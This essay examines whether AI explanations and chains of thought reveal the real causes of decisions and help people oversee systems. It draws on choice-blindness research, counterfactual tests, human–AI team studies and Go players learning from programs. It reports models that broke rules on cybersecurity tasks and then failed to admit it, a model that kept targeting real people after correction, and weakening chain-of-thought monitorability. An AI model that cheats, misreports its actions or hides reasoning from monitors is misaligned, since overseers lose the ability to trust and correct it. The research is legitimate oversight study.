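Even a faithful chain of thought shows only the reasoning that a model writes down, and newer models need to write down less. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, as Korbak and colleagues had expected.

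Asking a model afterwards what it did doesn't reliably reveal it. AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five sometimes broke the rules to finish. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), when models that had cheated were asked about it, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

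### People who explain choices they did not make

People also give confident reasons that are wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choices by qualities such as the fabric. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report that nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and that virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

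Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

Some early critics of this conclusion objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of a related study showed clear signs that people had access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to detect. The last pair may have felt softer to someone who had already handled three others. That person would correctly report the feeling that led to the choice and be mistaken only about its cause. A planted hint can similarly change the reasoning that a language model then writes down.

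Choice blindness experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know which option the person chose. In the first experiment, in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants pointed out the swap in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. If someone cites earrings that only the face they didn't choose is wearing, the earrings can't have caused the choice.

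*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many had cited but no research programme had developed. Later experiments produced similar results with sounds, textures, tastes and smells.

The 13% figure may exaggerate how often people are fooled, because some may notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents objected at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed something, though the later question may have influenced some of them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements as evidence that people can detect a swap without saying so. Detection also varies with the person and the task. In the study of adolescents and children,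 about half of the younger children noticed when researchers swapped toys.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice without knowing what caused it. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary life, because researchers designed the situations to separate the reasons people gave from the causes of their choices. The hint tests have the same limitation.

### Sound reasons that did not cause the choice

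A reason can support an answer even if it played no part in producing it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected cases of this kind by adding a remark to each question in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model was wrong without the remark, right with it, and did not mention the remark in its chain of thought. In such a case, every line of the reasoning may be valid, even though the user's remark changed the answer.

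This need not matter for a mathematical proof, or for the three-step argument that only one building schedule is possible. In both cases the reader can check the whole argument, and a valid argument rules out any other answer.

Most choices in hiring or planning, though, have good reasons on both sides, as with warehouse sites A and B. A sound justification for such a choice has to include a comparison of the two sides.

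People need to know the actual cause of a decision when they want to predict, correct or challenge the system. Suppose the employer tells Ben, the applicant whose test result kept him off the shortlist, that his CV shows little experience of managing staff. This may be true, and a recruiter might think it a good reason to reject him. But if the scorer gave it no weight, Ben could spend a year gaining that experience and get the same score. An engineer who relied on that reason to fix the system would change the wrong part.

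### Testing a stated reason

Changing the fact a reason refers to and running the system again can show whether the reason is invented. If an explanation says site A beat site B because of its low flood risk, the retailer could remove each quality from the score in turn and see whether A still wins.

| Quality removed | Site A | Site B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.5 | A |
| Cost | 37.0 | 34.0 | A |
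| Drive | 36.0 | 38.5 | B |
| Flood | 41.0 | 40.5 | A |

A still leads by half a point without the flood points, so the claim fails the test. Removing the drive points puts B ahead, which supports the explanation that A won because of its shorter drive.

A real reason can fail this test. If a plot costs too much and floods too often, dropping the flood limit won't let it through, even though flooding alone would have excluded it. The retailer would have to drop the cost limit as well to see the effect of the flood limit. With a language model, the tester also needs to run each version many times, because the model's answers can vary from run to run.

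AISI applied this kind of test to Claude Mythos 5 after agents running on the model had targeted real people during a cybersecurity exercise. The model justified its actions by concluding that the targets were simulated. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI then repeatedly edited the model's summary of the situation to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The model carried on at the same rate. If it had acted because it believed the targets were simulated, clear evidence that the target was real should have made some difference.

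The hint test instead changes something that the explanation leaves out. A faithful explanation should pass both kinds of test, meaning that the choice depends on the reasons it gives and does not depend heavily on anything it omits. The second condition is harder to establish, because testers first have to think of the omitted factor. They can routinely change the order of the options, the name on a CV or a user's stated opinion, but they can't be sure that they have thought of every factor. In the stocking experiment, a researcher who varied only the fabric, colour and price would not have discovered the effect of position.

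## Whether explanations help people judge and oversee such systems

A researcher who doubts a stated reason can rerun the system many times, but someone who supervises a system while it works may have only seconds to accept or overrule its choice. The Dutch steel company Hoogovens met this problem in the 1970s, in a mill that rolled hot slabs of steel into thin sheet. The steel grew longer as it got thinner, so each set of rollers had to run faster than the one before it. A wrong speed could stop the whole line, which was extremely expensive.

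Engineers had accurate mathematical models of the process, so the company put a computer in control. When the results still fell short, it kept the operators as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a malfunction. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators couldn't make sense of the line's behaviour under computer control. At first they wanted to step in even when the computer was running the line more accurately than they could. Once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when the computer needed correcting.

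This account roughly retells a 1977 magazine article and gives no figures for how often either mistake happened. The mill's computer also worked from models and did not search. The problem is still a general one. More trust in the computer would have prevented needless interventions but led to more missed failures, and less trust would have done the opposite. The operators needed a way to tell a malfunction from correct but unfamiliar behaviour.

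Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that a person who has to take over from a machine when something goes wrong needs more skill than usual, but loses that skill by rarely using it. Even a good explanation would not solve this problem.

### Four outcomes that studies often mix

An explanation may please the people who read it, make them trust the system more, improve their decisions, or help them catch the system's mistakes. It can do one of these without doing the others, and it can even improve decisions while making people worse at catching mistakes.

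Suppose a dispatcher reviews 1,000 vehicle assignments from a planner, of which 900 are good. Without explanations, the dispatcher accepts 80% of both the good and the bad assignments. With persuasive explanations, the dispatcher accepts 95% of both. When the dispatcher overrides the planner, the replacement is good 60% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good assignments accepted | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
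| Bad assignments accepted | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Good replacements after an override | 120 of 200 | 30 of 50 |
| Good decisions in total | 840 | 885 |
| Planner's mistakes caught | 20 | 5 |

The explanations only moved the dispatcher closer to accepting everything, which would have produced 900 good decisions and caught no mistakes. A study that counted good decisions would still report that the explanations helped. If the planner were right only 60% of the time, like the dispatcher, there would be 600 good decisions with or without explanations.

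### Liking an explanation

Most studies of explained search have asked people to rate explanations. The survey of 82 people did this for the transit planner, and Sironi, Wilbik and Winands did it for SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of touching blocks of the same colour. Removing a group of n blocks scores (n − 2)² points, so one group of 40 is worth 1,444 points, while two groups of 20 are worth only 648 together. Players therefore score more by merging groups before removing them, which takes planning.

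The researchers wrote nine kinds of explanation for moves chosen by MCTS. Some used statistics from the search, such as a highest score of 1,481 points and 3,307,849 evaluations of the move. Others used features of the board, such as larger groups or taller columns, and the rest combined the two. Each kind covered the chosen move alone, the move and its alternatives, or the moves expected to follow. The 22 participants, most of them AI experts who were new to the puzzle, rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 5.

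| Part of the search covered | Search statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Moves that follow | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

The ratings suggest that people want explanations in terms they already use. They are weak evidence about smaller differences between the kinds of explanation, because each kind came with a different board position, and some positions may have been easier to explain.

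The researchers also wrote one deliberately deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a different move. Participants rated it 3.55 on average for how understandable it was. Its average usefulness rating, 3.45, was higher than that of any of the three purely statistical explanations. Sironi and colleagues suggest that its length made it look complete and distracted people from checking whether the reasons fitted the move. A high rating therefore doesn't show that readers would notice a faulty explanation.

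### Trusting the system

Neither the SameGame survey nor the transit survey recorded whether people accepted the system's choices when it was wrong. The best-known evidence on that comes from systems that don't search. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people do three tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only its recommendations, while others also saw explanations.

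People and the AI system together did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This is the same kind of overreliance as in the dispatcher example, and the study could detect it because the AI system was as accurate as the people. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI system alone beat both the person and the team. In those studies, anything that persuaded people to agree with the system more often would have raised their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

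Search-based explanations may carry the same risk. A figure such as "54.91% chance of winning" looks precise even when it rests on flawed simulations. This is still a guess. To test it, someone would need to show people a mix of right and wrong choices from a search program and record which ones they accept.

### Deciding better with advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. It compared people working with AI systems against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better when people working alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI alone was more accurate.

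*AutoAnalysis* (2026) keeps this kind of comparison up to date with a program that automatically finds and adds new studies. Its latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps widely with the 2024 interval, so it doesn't show that combining people and AI has become less effective.

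These comparisons may be slightly unfair to the combinations of people and AI. If an experiment measures people and the AI system separately and uses the higher average as the standard, the optimizer's curse tends to make that standard slightly too high.

Both averages also pool systems that explain themselves with systems that don't, so they can't show what explanations contribute. They still matter to anyone who supervises a strong search program. A chess player who overrules a much stronger engine will usually be wrong, so an explanation that led the player to overrule it more often would lower the average quality of the moves.

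People also supervise systems to prevent rare, costly failures, not just to improve average quality. A steel company might accept slightly less accurate rolling if its operators prevented one very expensive stoppage a year. Most experiments use many small decisions of similar importance, so they provide little evidence about such failures.

### Deciding better after the advice has gone

Explanations might also teach people to make better decisions on their own. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested this with 60 chess players who knew the rules but were not experts. On each of three days, every participant played three endgames without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. They played against the chess engine Stockfish from positions that could be won in fewer than five moves.

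One group received no help. A second saw Stockfish's best move highlighted on the board. A third also saw a short written rationale, which a program composed from the factors with the most weight in Stockfish's scorer, such as king safety or a pawn's path to the far side. The fourth group's rationales could also mention captures, checks and checkmates, which Das and Chernova added because the scorer didn't represent them explicitly.

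In the games without help, only the group with the richer rationales did significantly better than the group that never received help. It also won more games than the group with highlighted moves, but its moves were not significantly better on average. The group with plain rationales did not do significantly better than the group with highlighted moves.

The result is a reason for caution about explaining a system by its scorer alone. An engine finds a checkmate by searching ahead, so a list of the scorer's main factors can omit the fact that matters most in an endgame. The richer rationales also gave players more information about the position, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of that information from the value of having a reason. The evidence that the additions made the difference is weak, because each group had about 15 people and the two groups with rationales did not differ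 significantly from each other.

Players who received the richer rationales were also more confident on all three days that they had improved, even though their results on the first day were no better than anyone else's. Because the engine always recommended its best move, the experiment couldn't test whether rationales help people reject bad advice.

### What Go professionals learned from programs

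A much larger body of evidence comes from professional Go players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but professionals could study only the moves it had played. In October 2017 a free program, Leela Zero, let them see the moves it had searched, its estimated chance of winning after each, and the play it predicted would follow. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used the time between the two events to test whether players learn more when they can see this information.

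They analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move they calculated

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would have given the player a 52% chance and the player's own move gave 48%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average was 3.52.

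The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but clearly narrowed after the release of Leela Zero, though only in each player's first 50 moves. Later positions may have been too complex, and too different from one game to the next, for players to apply what they had studied.

Shin and colleagues then compared players who had access to Go programs with players in military service. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months, during which professionals have little opportunity to use the programs. Players with access improved after Leela Zero's release, while those in military service showed no lasting improvement. This makes it less likely that some general change in the game caused the result.

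This evidence doesn't prove that seeing the program's variations and estimates was the cause. Leela Zero also gave players an opponent that was always available, and the essayist Henrik Karlsson notes that direct access made a huge amount of practice possible. Conscripts missed that practice too, along with much of their ordinary training. A better test would give two groups the same program and hide the variations and estimates from one of them.

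The dates also leave room for doubt. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, date the first public release of a strong program, Leela, to February 2017. Some professionals may therefore have been able to learn from Leela as well as from AlphaGo's moves for eight of the 19 months that Shin and colleagues treat as the AlphaGo period.

There is much less doubt that professionals learned something. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. Before a strong program became public, the players' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%, mainly because players made fewer and smaller blunders. Professionals are not allowed to consult programs during a match, so the change reflects what they had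 learned beforehand.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that players' decisions also improved between the 21st and 50th moves of a game, when there are so many possible positions that memorising the program's answers is practically impossible. Memorised openings therefore can't easily explain all of the improvement.

All of these studies use a program to judge the quality of the moves, so they partly measure agreement with programs. Results of games against a program are a more independent measure. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the commentator Park Jung-sang thought that winning even with three stones would have been difficult without ten years of training with AI. Three games can't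 establish much, since a player with only a 35% chance of winning each game would win at least two 28% of the time. Shin Jin-seo said he wasn't confident he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

### Learning without reasons, and its cost

Shin and colleagues use "the program's reasoning" to mean the candidate moves, estimates and continuations in a search record. Professionals apparently found this information useful although it contained no reasons in human terms. The four grandmasters who trained on AlphaZero's puzzles likewise improved without anyone describing the concepts to them. Even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in a TalkChess forum post by towforce (2026).

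This way of learning seems to depend on what the player already knows. Choi and colleagues studied corner openings, the first eight moves in a corner of the board, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The opening that became the most popular was almost never played before 2017 but soon made up 18.7% of the total. The best tenth of players adopted it more than the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that programs can't explain why an opening is better, and that top players are better able to work it out for themselves. A dispatcher or a job applicant has no comparable training, so they may learn far less from the same kind of record.

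Players also became more alike. For about 15 years, the four most popular openings made up between 8% and 13% of the total, but their share then rose to as much as 37%. This may be harmless in a game, but a person who has learned to judge positions as a program does is less useful as an independent check on it, and may share blind spots such as KataGo's misjudgement of surrounded rings of stones. That person would count as improved in the Go studies, which measure how closely moves match the program's standard.

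### When a mistake is easier to spot

An explanation helps people catch a mistake only if checking it takes less work than redoing the task. Otherwise, a careful supervisor gains nothing from reading it, and a busy one may skip checking because an explanation was given. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made this argument in 2023 to account for how rarely explanations had helped people and AI systems do better together than either did alone.

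Suppose a chess engine recommends a move, and the explanation given is that the move wins a rook. A club player can check this by playing through the next three moves on a board. If the explanation is instead that the move wins 62% of simulations, the player can check it only by running another search.

Reading an explanation can be faster than redoing a decision, but it helps a supervisor catch a mistake only if the mistake shows up in the explanation. Suppose a supervisor has five hours to review 60 decisions. Redoing a decision takes 30 minutes and reveals 90% of mistakes, so redoing ten at random catches about 15% of all mistakes. Reading an explanation takes five minutes, so the supervisor could instead read all 60. If half of the mistakes are visible in the explanations and the supervisor spots 90% of those, reading catches 45% of all mistakes. But if only one mistake in ten is visible,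 reading catches 9%, which is worse than redoing ten decisions.

Whether an explanation reveals a mistake depends on where the mistake happened. If the retailer's system explains that it ranked site A above site B because the drive is shorter, the staff can check the route on a map and discover that it uses a closed bridge. They wouldn't discover that a mistyped price had removed a better site, because the explanation covers only A and B. KataGo's variations might not reveal its blind spot either, because they depend on the network that has the blind spot.

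A maze experiment published by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 fits this account. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve without help, because checking the explanation then saved effort, but they made little difference when the maze was easy.

The developers who looked for errors in a strategy game's search tree, and the people who judged the prover's mathematics solutions, could also find mistakes. In both cases the explanation showed the mistake to someone who already knew the rules it broke. But the developers knew that the program had lost every game they examined, while a supervisor doesn't usually know in advance which decisions went wrong.

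### Honest and dishonest advisers

Mistakes are harder to catch when the source of the explanation is trying to hide them. In 2023 users of the online forum LessWrong tried to study this with chess. A weak player faced a stronger opponent and took advice from several much better players. Some advisers wanted the weak player to win and others secretly wanted the player to lose, but all gave reasons for the moves they suggested. The weak player stood in for people who must rely on AI systems that know more than they do and may not be honest.

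If one adviser is honest and two are dishonest, but all three give reasons, the player can't identify the honest one just by whether it offers an explanation. A player who picks an adviser at random will choose the honest one a third of the time. Going with the majority would be worse if the dishonest advisers agreed with each other. The player has to find a claim they can test on the board, such as a line of play that supposedly wins a piece. A dishonest adviser can make this harder by giving good advice for most of the game and bad advice at a single critical moment.

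The forum's users played only a few such games. A game can show that a liar's reasons can fool a particular player, but not how often they do. If the weak player lost three games out of three, the true chance of winning with these advisers could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 25% to 50% would take about 55 games with the advisers and 55 without them. The dozens of moves in a game can't be counted as separate trials, because the player's opinion of each adviser carries over from one move to the next.

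In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a larger study of dishonest experts, judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read. In one arrangement, two experts who had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted passages in support. In the other, a single expert argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one expert.

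One debate was about whether a fictional factory was more like advanced automation or artificial intelligence. The debater for automation quoted a passage in which the whole plant was controlled from one point. A quotation like this can be accurate and still support the wrong answer. A judge who hears only one expert cannot know which passages that expert left out, but an opposing debater has a reason to find them.

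The same arrangement could work for a chess move if one adviser had to show how the other's plan fails. It would be most useful where a short line of play can show which adviser is right. In many positions, though, the advisers' disagreement depends on a judgement about who will stand better twenty moves later, and a weak player can't check that by following either argument.
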